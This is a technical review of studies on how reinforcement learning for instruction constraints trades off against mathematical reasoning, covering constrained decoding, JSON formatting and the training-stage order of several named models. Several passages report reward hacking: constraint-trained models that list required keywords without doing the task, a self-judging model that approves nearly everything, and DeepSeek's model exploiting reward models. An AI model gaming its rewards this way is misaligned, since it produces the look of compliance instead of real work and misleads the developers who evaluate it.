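Rewarding a model for meeting constraints can also make it harder to train on mathematics afterwards. Wei and colleagues studied this effect in both directions with Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained one copy of each model on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding correct boxed answers, and another copy on IFTrain, rewarding only responses that met every constraint. They then tested each copy on the other's task, with 32 responses per prompt.

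| Change after RL on mathematics (points) | pass@1 | best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen3-8B-Base | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| IFBench, Qwen3-8B-Base | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| IFBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.6 | −3.7 |

The rise in pass@1 agrees with *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where RL on 8,000 mathematics problems also raised IFEval scores. The fall in best@32 was new. Before training, the model complied with many prompts in some attempts but not in others. After training, it always complied with some of these prompts and never with others. A user who sees one response is more likely to get one that complies, but a developer who next wants to train compliance has fewer prompts that GRPO can learn from.

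Constraint RL harmed mathematical reasoning more than mathematics RL harmed constraint following. On AIME problems, best@k fell for every $k$ from 4 to 32. On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share on which every attempt failed rose from 20.3% to 64.1% after constraint RL, whereas mathematics RL lowered it to 11.7%.

Wei and colleagues also sorted responses by their first 64 characters into those that start a derivation ("To solve", "Let's") and those that start with an answer ("Answer:", "The answer is"). A model that answers immediately has no chain of thought to help it reach the answer. As constraint RL went on, immediate answers increasingly replaced derivations, and best@32 fell.

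### The first word of the response

To find where the models had changed, Wei and colleagues gave each trained model the same responses, written by its base model, and compared next-token predictions at every position. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for predictions with no overlap.

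The difference was largest at the first token for both models, both kinds of training and all three benchmarks. For Qwen3 after constraint RL, it averaged 0.595 at the first token of AIME responses, 0.063 over the next three, and 0.004 in the interior. The most likely first word was "Alright" or "To" after mathematics RL and "Answer" after constraint RL.

RL mostly reordered choices to which the base model already gave high probability. At the 10% of positions where predictions changed most, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three in 89% to 99% of cases. The opening after constraint RL was an exception, because the base models had given the new top choice average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4%.

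*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also finds that a small number of tokens matter a great deal. A base model wrote each response, except that the RL-trained model supplied the token wherever their choices differed, which was at about 4.5% of tokens. This raised the base model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 12.5% to 23.1%, the same score as the RL-trained model. These replacements could come anywhere in a response, whereas Wei and colleagues found the largest change at the start.

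To test whether the change at the first token lowered the mathematics score, Wei and colleagues took the models trained on constraints, forced each response to begin as a derivation, and let the model write the rest. This raised best@32 for both models on both AIME and MATH-500 without further training. Much of the mathematical ability had therefore survived constraint RL, but the models rarely began a response in a way that used it.

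Starting with a derivation helps a model that constraint RL has changed, but the reverse intervention, forcing an untrained model to start with an answer, had mixed results. It lowered best@32 for Qwen3, as expected, but a similar opening made no difference or even helped for Qwen2.5-Math. Qwen2.5-Math had much more mathematics in its pretraining and may work through a problem even after the word "Answer", but the experiment doesn't test this.

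A further test on Qwen3 forced the same answer-like token at later positions. The token suppressed derivations only near the start, but best@32 varied too much across positions to show a clear pattern.

### Neither order worked well

Next, Wei and colleagues trained each model on the second task. When mathematics training came after constraint training, the share of problems with both successful and failed attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, which left little training signal for GRPO. Derivations did not recover to the level they reached under mathematics training alone, and the model still failed every attempt on 50.8% of problems, a far larger share than before any training.

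The share of mixed problems fell partly because the model began solving some of them every time. Over the same 20 steps, the share of problems it always solved rose from under 1% to 47.7%. I doubt that a model could learn so much mathematics so quickly. It more likely recovered something it could already do, such as putting its answer in the box that the verifier requires. If so, the earlier loss in mathematics was partly a loss of answer format. The second stage was very short, so the result doesn't show whether longer training or harder sampling would have helped with the remaining half.

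When training on constraints followed training on mathematics, compliance improved but most of the gains in mathematics disappeared. A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its state after the first stage might prevent this, so Wei and colleagues tried four strengths from 0 to 0.12. The weaker penalties only delayed the loss. The strongest preserved most of the gains in mathematics but produced the smallest improvement in compliance.

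Before constraint RL, they also tried to protect the derivations by fine-tuning Qwen3 on 50 correct solutions that all opened with a derivation. With light fine-tuning, only 3.3% of AIME responses opened with an answer after 70 steps of RL, and the model still solved 40% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts. By step 100, every response opened with an answer. Heavier fine-tuning on the same solutions did not preserve the derivation-first form any longer. This counts against the idea that SFT fixes the form and RL then works within it, because RL replaced the form when a different one earned more reward.

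The last repair was on-policy distillation. The student model generates its own responses and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. With the finished constraint model as the teacher, the student's average score on a 128-problem sample of MATH-500 fell from 34.3% to 8.8%. Earlier checkpoints made better teachers. The checkpoint from step 20 produced the only student that improved at mathematics, by 0.9 points. The student trained from the step 40 checkpoint had the best IFEval score, 81.4%, but it took shortcuts more often than it gave substantive answers.

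Shortcuts had also become common in the teacher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro audited the responses that passed the checkers after constraint RL and classed 73.5% of them as superficial, for example because they listed the required keywords without doing the task. Constraint RL had therefore taught the models to be brief in the way Yoon and colleagues describe, and answering mathematics problems immediately may be the same habit on a different task.

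### Right and compliant in the same response

A user who adds a constraint to a math problem needs a response that is both correct and compliant. Wei and colleagues measured this on MathIF, which constrains the whole response, and ReasonIF, which constrains only the reasoning. They used separate 720-step runs of Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Test | Training | Correct (%) | Compliant (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
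| MathIF | None | 35.9 | 25.0 | 9.4 |
| MathIF | Mathematics | 47.2 | 25.3 | 11.8 |
| MathIF | Constraints | 37.7 | 43.1 | 14.8 |
| ReasonIF | None | 46.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| ReasonIF | Mathematics | 52.2 | 23.5 | 12.6 |
| ReasonIF | Constraints | 43.8 | 39.1 | 17.1 |

Constraint RL produced the most responses that were both correct and compliant, even though the task was mathematics, because compliance was rarer than correctness and had more room to rise. The joint scores are close to the product of the two separate scores. For mathematics RL on MathIF, 47.2% of 25.3% is 11.9%, and the observed joint score was 11.8%. So on average, correct responses were about as likely to comply as incorrect ones, and the joint scores are low mostly because both separate scores are low.

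These figures fit poorly with the collapse in mathematics after constraint RL. A model with seven times as much constraint training solved slightly more MathIF problems than the base model, and its solve rate on ReasonIF was only 2.9 points lower. The joint tests contain easier problems and measure average success instead of best@32, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Chance may also explain some of it, since Wei and colleagues trained each configuration with only one random seed. The exact course of the two-stage runs is therefore much less certain than the finding that pass@1 and best@32 moved in opposite directions, which is fairly secure because it held in both models and on both benchmarks.

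### When training on instructions improved mathematics

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. After RL on 56,339 instruction-following prompts and no mathematics, the model became better at mathematics.

DeepSeek-R1 rewarded compliance with a checklist. It first turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, typically five to eight. For a request for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the questions would be "Are there exactly three bullet points?", "Is each one about Paris?" and "Is the word 'travel' absent?" During RL, another language model answered each question about each response, and the reward rose with the share of yes answers.

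A checklist makes an unreliable judge less noisy by averaging several yes-or-no verdicts. A single verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. If the judge's errors on $K$ questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, or about 0.03 for eight questions. The drawback is that incomplete responses earn partial credit. With the smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, checklists raised the IFEval score to 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for a single verdict. With the 120-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict did slightly better.

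For comparison, Dash and colleagues also trained with program checks like IFEval's own, and ran SFT on responses written by GPT-OSS-120B.

| Training of Command R7B (%) | IFEval | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| RL, checklist judged by GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| RL, checklist judged by GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 |
| RL, program checks | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |
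| SFT on GPT-OSS-120B responses | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |

SFT improved compliance less than any of the RL runs and made mathematics worse, which is close to the reverse of the usual division of labour. However, RL's gains in mathematics are small, at most 13 problems on MATH-500, and Dash and colleagues report the best of several learning rates for each setting. There is stronger evidence that RL on instructions did not harm mathematics.

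A learned judge can also fail by approving too much. When the model being trained served as its own judge, it learned to answer "yes" to nearly everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalising undeserved approval prevented the collapse, but the score rose only to 77.0%.

The reward could explain why these results differ from those of Wei and colleagues. If a checklist requires each bullet point to be about Paris, an empty answer can't get full marks, so the model has to keep doing the task. Dash and colleagues' comparison supports part of this explanation, since mathematics performance improved clearly with the checklists and hardly at all with the program checks. But the program checks didn't lower it either, so rewarding only program checks isn't enough to cause the kind of collapse that Wei and colleagues saw.

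The starting models differed more. Command R7B had already been through SFT on mathematics and code, and solved 87.6% of MATH-500. Wei and colleagues started with base models, which have no comparable habit of reasoning for RL to preserve. Pyatkin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their Tülu 3 model, which had been through SFT and DPO, scored 84.3% on grade-school mathematics before constraint RL and 83.2% after. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on constraints directly from the base model scored 15.3%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute that low score to the lack of post-training, but a habit of answering immediately could have contributed.

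A third possibility is that the checker did not read the models' reasoning. In Wei and colleagues' training, the constraints applied to the whole response, so every line of a derivation was another chance to use a forbidden word. If a model reasons in a separate block and the checker reads only what follows, a long derivation can't break a constraint and may help the model plan a compliant answer. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. With the checker's reward alone, the two models with thinking on improved in 9 of 18 comparisons on the tests with written criteria, while the three configurations without thinking improved in 5 of 27. Separate reasoning seems to reduce the damage, but the quality of answers on IFBench fell in thinking mode too.

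These explanations overlap, because models that have learned to reason through SFT usually also keep their reasoning separate. The rewards also differ in detail. Wei and colleagues gave no reward for partial compliance and used different constraint types from Dash and colleagues. No experiment here varies one factor while holding the others fixed.

A developer can also reward both goals in the same run. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, took models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained them on constraints mixed with 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. Its scores fell from 51.2% to 49.9% on AIME 2024 and from 38.7% to 36.0% on AIME 2025, but its average over six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%.

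## Whether formatting competes with reasoning within a single response

Most of the losses described so far appeared after training changed a model's weights. A finished model can also lose accuracy when a prompt asks it to solve a problem and write valid JSON in the same response. Its weights stay the same, so the fix may be a different procedure rather than different training. In this section, "format" means answer format.

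### The request and the mask

A developer who wants JSON can ask for it in the prompt, use constrained decoding, or do both. Constrained decoding permits only tokens that keep the output valid. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others:

$$p_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbb{1}[y_t \text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

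Here $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem about Eliza, who earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly calculated her pay for 45 hours, $460, when it answered in ordinary prose, but failed when it had to use a set format.

Suppose a schema puts the answer before the explanation. A response might then be:

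```
{"answer": 450, "reason": "Eliza worked 45 hours at $10 an hour."}
```

The model had to choose a number before it had worked out the overtime rate. Suppose that after `{"answer": ` it would start explaining 60% of the time, write 450 20% of the time, write 460 10% of the time, and write some other number 10% of the time. Constrained decoding rules out the explanation, which raises 450 to 50% and 460 to 25%. If the explanation would have led to the correct answer of 460 in 90% of cases, the unconstrained model is right 64% of the time and the constrained model 25%.

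A strict parser reverses this ranking. It accepts only valid JSON, so the unconstrained model gets credit for 10% of its responses. Whether constrained decoding seems to help or hurt therefore depends partly on how a study scores correct answers in the wrong format.

The alternative is to reason first and convert afterwards:

```
Regular pay is 40 × $10 = $400. The overtime rate is 1.2 × $10 = $12,
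so 5 hours add $60. The total is $460.
{"answer": 460}
```

If the model reasons freely first, constrained decoding applies only to the last line, where the model copies a number it has already written. A second call to the model can convert the answer to the required format. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both steps in a single response by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token that switches the constraint on. A compromise is to keep everything in JSON but put a "reason" field before the "answer" field.

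In a 2024 study, Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, though they also found that JSON mode often helped with classification. The order of the JSON fields affected the results. On a task that asks for the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the structured and unstructured prompts were not comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or any fields. With a better prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77% on the last-letter task with the format enforced and 73% without. Kurt's company, .txt, sells structured-output software, but his criticism of the prompts still holds. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) accepted that the study had major flaws but still reached the conclusion in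 its own title.

### Most of the cost comes from the request

To separate the two causes, a study has to keep the prompt fixed and switch only the constraint on or off. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did this with six open-weight models and also tested four API-only models. The tests covered mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX), with thinking turned off. A correct answer counted even if the layout was invalid.

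On the open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed one when the format was requested but not enforced. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy for free-form answers was 61.5%.

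Some of the apparent loss came from scoring. The average loss on MATH-500 was 10.1 points when Lee and colleagues extracted the answers with a program, but 6.6 points when a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, because the program had missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup.

The remaining loss seems to come from changes in how the models reasoned. Structured responses were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the response length changed a lot in either direction. A format can also improve reasoning. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-form answers to logic puzzles, and a format with a reasoning field stopped this.

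Separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. On MATH-500, the six models lost between 5 and 10 points when they reasoned and formatted in the same call. When they answered freely and reformatted in a second call, they scored between 1 point below and 3 points above their free-form baselines. Across all the tests, the second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Turning thinking on improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11.

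Some of these gains are too large to come only from recovering the accuracy lost to formatting. With thinking on, OLMo 3 7B scored 15 points higher on graduate-level science questions after reformatting than with its free-form answers. Thinking had lowered its free-form score from 43.3% to 31.8%, probably because many responses reached the 8,192-token limit. The second call may have supplied answers missing from the first.

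Of the API models, only the older GPT-5 nano lost accuracy on average when asked for a format, dropping 5.2 points. GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were all slightly more accurate with a format than in free form. The more recent *Prove What You Can* (2026) found similar results with a JSON schema that included free-text reasoning fields. It tested five small models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain of thought on one logic dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

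### When the mask itself does harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the mask cannot make a correct answer less likely if the reasoning before it is fixed and the answer fits the required format. The mask divides the answer's probability by each $Z_t$, and no $Z_t$ is above 1. In the overtime example, the probability of 460 rises from 10% to 25%. Their proof does not account for the explanation the model would have written without the mask, and they acknowledge that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt.

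In their experiments on open models, enforcing the format usually helped, but their scoring was strict and counted even JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on grade-school mathematics under constrained decoding because almost none of its unconstrained output was in the required form. Some constraints also revealed part of the answer. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then wrote JSON, whether or not the software enforced the JSON. Its score rose to 71.0% only when the software also required exactly four letters.

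A fairer comparison keeps the constraints on the answer the same and changes only where the reasoning appears. The harder task below is to give the last letters of eight names.

| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics, reasoning inside JSON | Mathematics, reasoning first | Eight names, reasoning inside JSON | Eight names, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8 | 77.8 | 2.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 91.4 | 39.6 | 47.3 |
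| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 93.9 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | – | 81.1 | 83.9 |

Reasoning first did better in every row, and its advantage was larger on the harder task. On that task, the advantage was smallest for the strongest model.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that enforcing JSON with a mask lowered one model's accuracy much more than asking for JSON did. On 200 grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9% in free form, 80.5% when asked for JSON and 55.2% when the software enforced it. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 90.9%, 95.1% and 93.9%.

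In tests by Lee and colleagues, enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points, while enforcing JSON did not lower it. Under the XML constraint, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON. On average, enforcing a format affects performance less than asking for it does, but a developer can't assume this holds for a particular model and format.

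### Spare capacity, long schemas and token limits

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that formatting lowers accuracy only when a model has little spare capacity. The main test used 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH dataset and a long JSON schema. Besides the solution, the schema required a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, likely pitfalls, a check on each step and an alternative method.

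A model might do badly with this schema because of the JSON or because of the extra writing. Fan therefore added a control prompt for the same information in prose under plain headings.

| Accuracy (%) | "Think step by step" | Same information in prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

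Based on the control, 8 of the 36 points Haiku lost came from the extra content and 28 from the JSON format.

Even that division overstates the effect of JSON on Haiku's reasoning, because responses were limited to 2,048 tokens and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached that limit. With 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, only 4.7 points below its step-by-step score and above the 80.7% for the prose control. Most of the 36 points therefore came from solutions that were cut off. Truncation also affected Verma's first free-form result for Qwen3-8B, which was 27.2% because thinking was on and the responses ended before the answer.

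GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence that reasoning and formatting compete. None of its JSON responses reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score by only 2 points.

The claim that formatting doesn't reduce a strong model's accuracy is less secure. When Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, although its results in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, which is possible but untested.

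Schema length also matters a great deal. With a short schema containing one reasoning field and one answer field, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, about the same as in free form. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56.3% to 17.0% because it left no place to reason. JSON's brackets and quotation marks seem to have little effect on scores by themselves.

This complicates Fan's test of delayed formatting, in which the model solved the problem in prose and then converted the solution to JSON within the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. But the delayed version also used a much shorter schema. Haiku scored 86.0% when it reasoned inside a schema of similar length, so the shorter schema could explain its whole gain. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% in that condition, so it probably benefited from the delay.

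Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than any in the main test, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 AIME problems when it had to answer in JSON. Fan takes this as a sign that even leading models lose accuracy on hard enough problems when they must answer in JSON. However, the difference is seven problems, and chance could plausibly explain it ($p = 0.092$). With extended thinking, the gap shrank to 2.3 points.

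### What this means for training

If a separate stretch of reasoning removes most of the conflict, the trade-off between reasoning and format depends partly on when the model has to produce the format. A reward that applies a layout rule only to the final answer would leave the reasoning unconstrained. The models that Wei and colleagues trained on constraints skipped the derivation, and such a reward should make that less likely.

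*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) suggests another reason to delay the format during RL. When the prompt asked for a word, requiring JSON reduced the number of different words from 52 to 36. If formatting similarly reduced the variety of rollouts on reasoning problems, GRPO would have less to learn from.

Postponing the format does not always work. A rule about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use, has to apply while the model reasons. In writing tasks, the whole text is the answer, so there is no short answer to copy into the format afterward. Lee and colleagues found that asking for LaTeX made the writing worse even after they removed the markup. A second call recovered part of the loss, but thinking did not reliably help.

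Timing can't explain all the damage from training either, since Huan and colleagues saw compliance fall even after SFT on solutions without long reasoning. Repeating the constraint before the answer also did little for a model that had never learned to follow it.

A developer could separate the two causes by testing checkpoints from before and after training, once with reasoning and formatting in the same response and once with formatting left to a second call. If the second call restores the trained model's score, the model has kept the ability, and the drop came from doing both tasks in one response. The forced derivations in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, a related test, recovered part of the mathematics performance lost to constraint training.

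## How developers order the training stages

Developers of full-scale models usually run several stages of both SFT and RL, and a few publish test scores after every stage. In this section, "format" means instruction compliance unless otherwise noted. IFEval measures compliance, and AIME 2024 measures reasoning.

Four reports cover both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI) gives scores for R1-Zero and for each checkpoint on the way to R1. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) follows Nvidia models of two sizes through five RL stages. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers the last three of the four stages behind Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints as well as the scores.

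| Model | After this stage | IFEval (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL on reasoning, no SFT | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cold-start SFT (Dev1) | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| | RL on reasoning (Dev2) | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| | SFT with general data (Dev3) | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| | Mixed RL (final R1) | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B-Thinking | SFT | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| | RL on human preferences | 45.5 | 86.4 |
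| | RL on instructions | 83.3 | 85.6 |
| | RL on mathematics | 84.7 | 90.2 |
| | RL on competitive programming | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| | RL on software repair | 83.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Cold start, then RL on reasoning | 73.0 | 83.8 |
| | SFT to add a non-thinking mode | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| | General RL | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | SFT | 83.9 | 73.5 |
| | DPO | 80.6 | 76.0 |
| | RL, 750 steps | 89.0 | 76.8 |
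| | RL, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 80.6 |

The scores are comparable from stage to stage within a model. Comparisons between models are less reliable because the developers used different test settings.

### DeepSeek-R1: two rounds of SFT and RL

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero and R1 separately, starting both from the same base model. R1's training began with a cold start on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. The resulting checkpoint, Dev1, scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval and 19 points lower on AIME 2024.

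DeepSeek-AI calls the lower AIME score a partial degradation and attributes it to the small size of the cold-start dataset. The cold start was still a large improvement over the base model. R1-Zero scored 15.6% at the start of its training, and Dev1 scored 59.0%. That gain is about two thirds of the whole rise from the base model to the final R1. Part of it may come from answer format, and part may come indirectly from RL, since *DeepSeek-R1* describes distilling into other models the reasoning that R1-Zero learned through RL.

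The stage table has no IFEval score for the base model, so R1-Zero's 46.6% doesn't show that RL made the model worse at following instructions. The score may be low only because nobody had trained the model to follow them.

The next stage, RL on reasoning, best fits the slogan "supervised fine-tuning for format, reinforcement learning for reasoning." It raised the score on AIME, which tests mathematical reasoning, by 15 points and the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 0.3 points.

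For the third stage, DeepSeek-AI sampled new responses, kept the good ones, and ran SFT on a mixture of reasoning and general data. This improved both instruction following and problem solving. The resulting model, Dev3, gained 6.1 points on IFEval and 4.1 on AIME. Its score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the added general and software-engineering data.

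The last stage was 1,700 steps of RL with two kinds of reward. Rules scored answers to reasoning problems, while reward models, trained to predict human judgements, scored answers to general requests. DeepSeek-AI used the reward models only in the final 400 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when it trained on their scores for longer. The IFEval score rose by another 5.2 points, nearly as much as in the preceding SFT stage. The score on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality scored by an AI judge, rose from 75.6 to 92.3.

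The final R1 beat R1-Zero by 1.9 points on AIME but scored lower on two other reasoning tests, GPQA Diamond (71.5% versus 75.8%) and a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% versus 88.1%). Making the model readable and compliant may have weakened its reasoning, although two separate training runs can also differ for other reasons.

### Nemotron-Cascade: preferences, then constraints, then mathematics

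Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first used SFT to train the models on millions of worked solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1 and its update, R1-0528. They then ran five RL stages, each covering one kind of task. The stages went from general to specialised so that training on everyday requests would not overwrite skills in mathematics or code.

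Preference training also came early because it made the models less wordy. The reward model gave low scores to unfinished responses, and the models learned to repeat themselves less. The 8-billion-parameter Thinking model improved from 59.6% to 70.3% on LiveCodeBench, even though the researchers had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the preference prompts. Some of this gain probably came from finishing more solutions within the length limit. An earlier version of the pipeline put mathematics and code before preferences. Wang and colleagues moved preference training ahead of them because mathematics RL then started from a higher score and needed fewer steps.

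The improvement came with a drop of 20.8 points on IFEval. The researchers say this happened because many preference prompts resembled IFEval requests, and the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that people like, even when these conflicted with a strict constraint. For example, a reader may like a fuller answer even if it breaks a word limit. The IFBench score did not fall, but at 23.2% it had little room to fall.

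RL on instructions then raised IFEval from 45.5% to 83.3%. Using only a program to check the constraints would have created the opposite problem, and in early experiments such a reward made the models worse at chat. For the Thinking models, the researchers therefore combined the checker with the reward model:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \operatorname{sigmoid}(z_i) & \text{if response } i \text{ meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

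Here $z_i$ is the reward model's score for the response, in standard deviations above or below the group's mean. A compliant response gets a reward of 1.73 if it scores one standard deviation above the mean and 1.27 if it scores one below. A response that breaks a constraint gets zero, however good it is, so quality only ranks the responses that comply. Once every response in a group complies, only quality affects the update.

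With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model lost 3.6 points on ArenaHard but stayed 14.6 points above its level after SFT.

Wang and colleagues trained a second 8-billion-parameter model that could answer with or without thinking, and ran its instruction stage only with thinking off. Its IFEval score with thinking on still reached 85.3%, and its AIME scores did not fall. Running the instruction stage before the preference stage gave much worse results, though they publish no figures for that order.

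Instruction training shortened the models' reasoning, and the Thinking model's score on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points before rising by 7.9 in the mathematics stage. Its IFEval score stayed between 83.1% and 84.7% through all three specialised stages. The conflict was much milder than in the small-scale experiments by Wei and colleagues, probably because Nvidia's models had already learned to reason from millions of solutions.

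RL also raised the larger model's score on LiveCodeBench above that of its teacher, R1-0528, which scored 74.8%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.1% after imitating the teacher, 75.2% after preference RL and 78.0% after RL on programming.

To keep responses readable, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 in the mathematics stage to any response that mixed languages. The same penalty hurt performance on code, probably because GRPO can reinforce wrong programs just for staying in one language. This may also explain DeepSeek-R1's small loss in coding. In the programming stage, the researchers therefore gave mixed-language responses 0, the same reward as wrong programs, so a group that contains only these two kinds of response no longer affects the update.

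### The successor reversed the order

Three months later, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instruction training first and preference training later. Their model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. They write that the best order "is not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves.

They expected later stages to repair any damage to chat quality, so they could use the constraint checker without a reward model and maximize compliance. This plan works only if preference training leaves compliance intact. Preference training had lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points in the first pipeline, but Yang and colleagues report a negligible effect.

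A better reward model may be the reason. The new one reasons about two responses before it scores them, and Wang and colleagues had suggested this kind of model as a remedy. But the preference stage was also much shorter, at about 30 steps instead of 800, and it included a KL penalty that the first pipeline lacked. Any of these changes could have protected compliance, and no published experiment separates their effects.

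The model's ability to follow instructions barely changed during later training. Yang and colleagues report that it scored 83.1% on IFBench after the instruction stage, and that the final model scored 82.9% after further training on preferences, long documents, programming and software repair.

Their second RL stage mixed multiple-choice science questions (55% of the data), tool use (30%) and structured output (15%). Scores on knowledge, tool use and IFBench improved, and the researchers saw no losses on other tests. Structured output is a matter of answer format, which is SFT's job according to the slogan, but this pipeline trains it with RL.

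### Qwen3 and Olmo 3

The developers of Qwen3 used as few cold-start examples and training steps as they could, to leave RL more room to improve the model. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, describes a cold start with tens of millions of examples, intended to give a 3-billion-parameter model a stronger and more stable basis for reasoning. The term "cold start" therefore no longer implies brief training on format. Model size may matter here, since weaker models gained more from SFT in the experiments on visual mathematics.

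Qwen3-32B scored 83.8% on AIME 2024 and 73.0% on IFEval after reasoning RL, its second training stage. The third stage used SFT to add a mode for answering without thinking. To preserve the model's reasoning ability, the developers sampled the thinking examples from the model itself. The fourth stage was RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following and tool use.

Together, these two stages raised IFEval by 12 points but lowered AIME 2024 by 2.4 points and LiveCodeBench by 2.7. *Qwen3 Technical Report* suggests that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model on hard problems, and the developers accepted this in exchange for versatility. The AIME loss was small, equal to less than one problem out of 30.

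The same stages taught the model a formatting convention that lets users switch thinking on or off by putting a tag in a message. SFT introduced the convention, and RL made the model apply it reliably. On an in-house test in which the tags changed during a conversation, the model's score rose from 88.7 after SFT to 98.9 after RL.

In Olmo 3, DPO comes between SFT and RL. In the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the IFEval score by 3.3 points and raised the AIME 2024 score by 2.5. RL on a mixture of mathematics, code, instructions and chat then raised IFEval by 8.4 points and AIME by only 0.8. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued RL from 750 steps to 2,300. IFBench rose from 47.6% to 68.1% and AIME 2024 from 76.8% to 80.6%, and the scores were still improving when the team ran out of computing time.

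By contrast, chat quality as measured by AlpacaEval 2 fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 after the first 750 steps and 69.1 at the end, the same score as after SFT. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that later OLMo 3 checkpoints follow constraints better but give worse answers.

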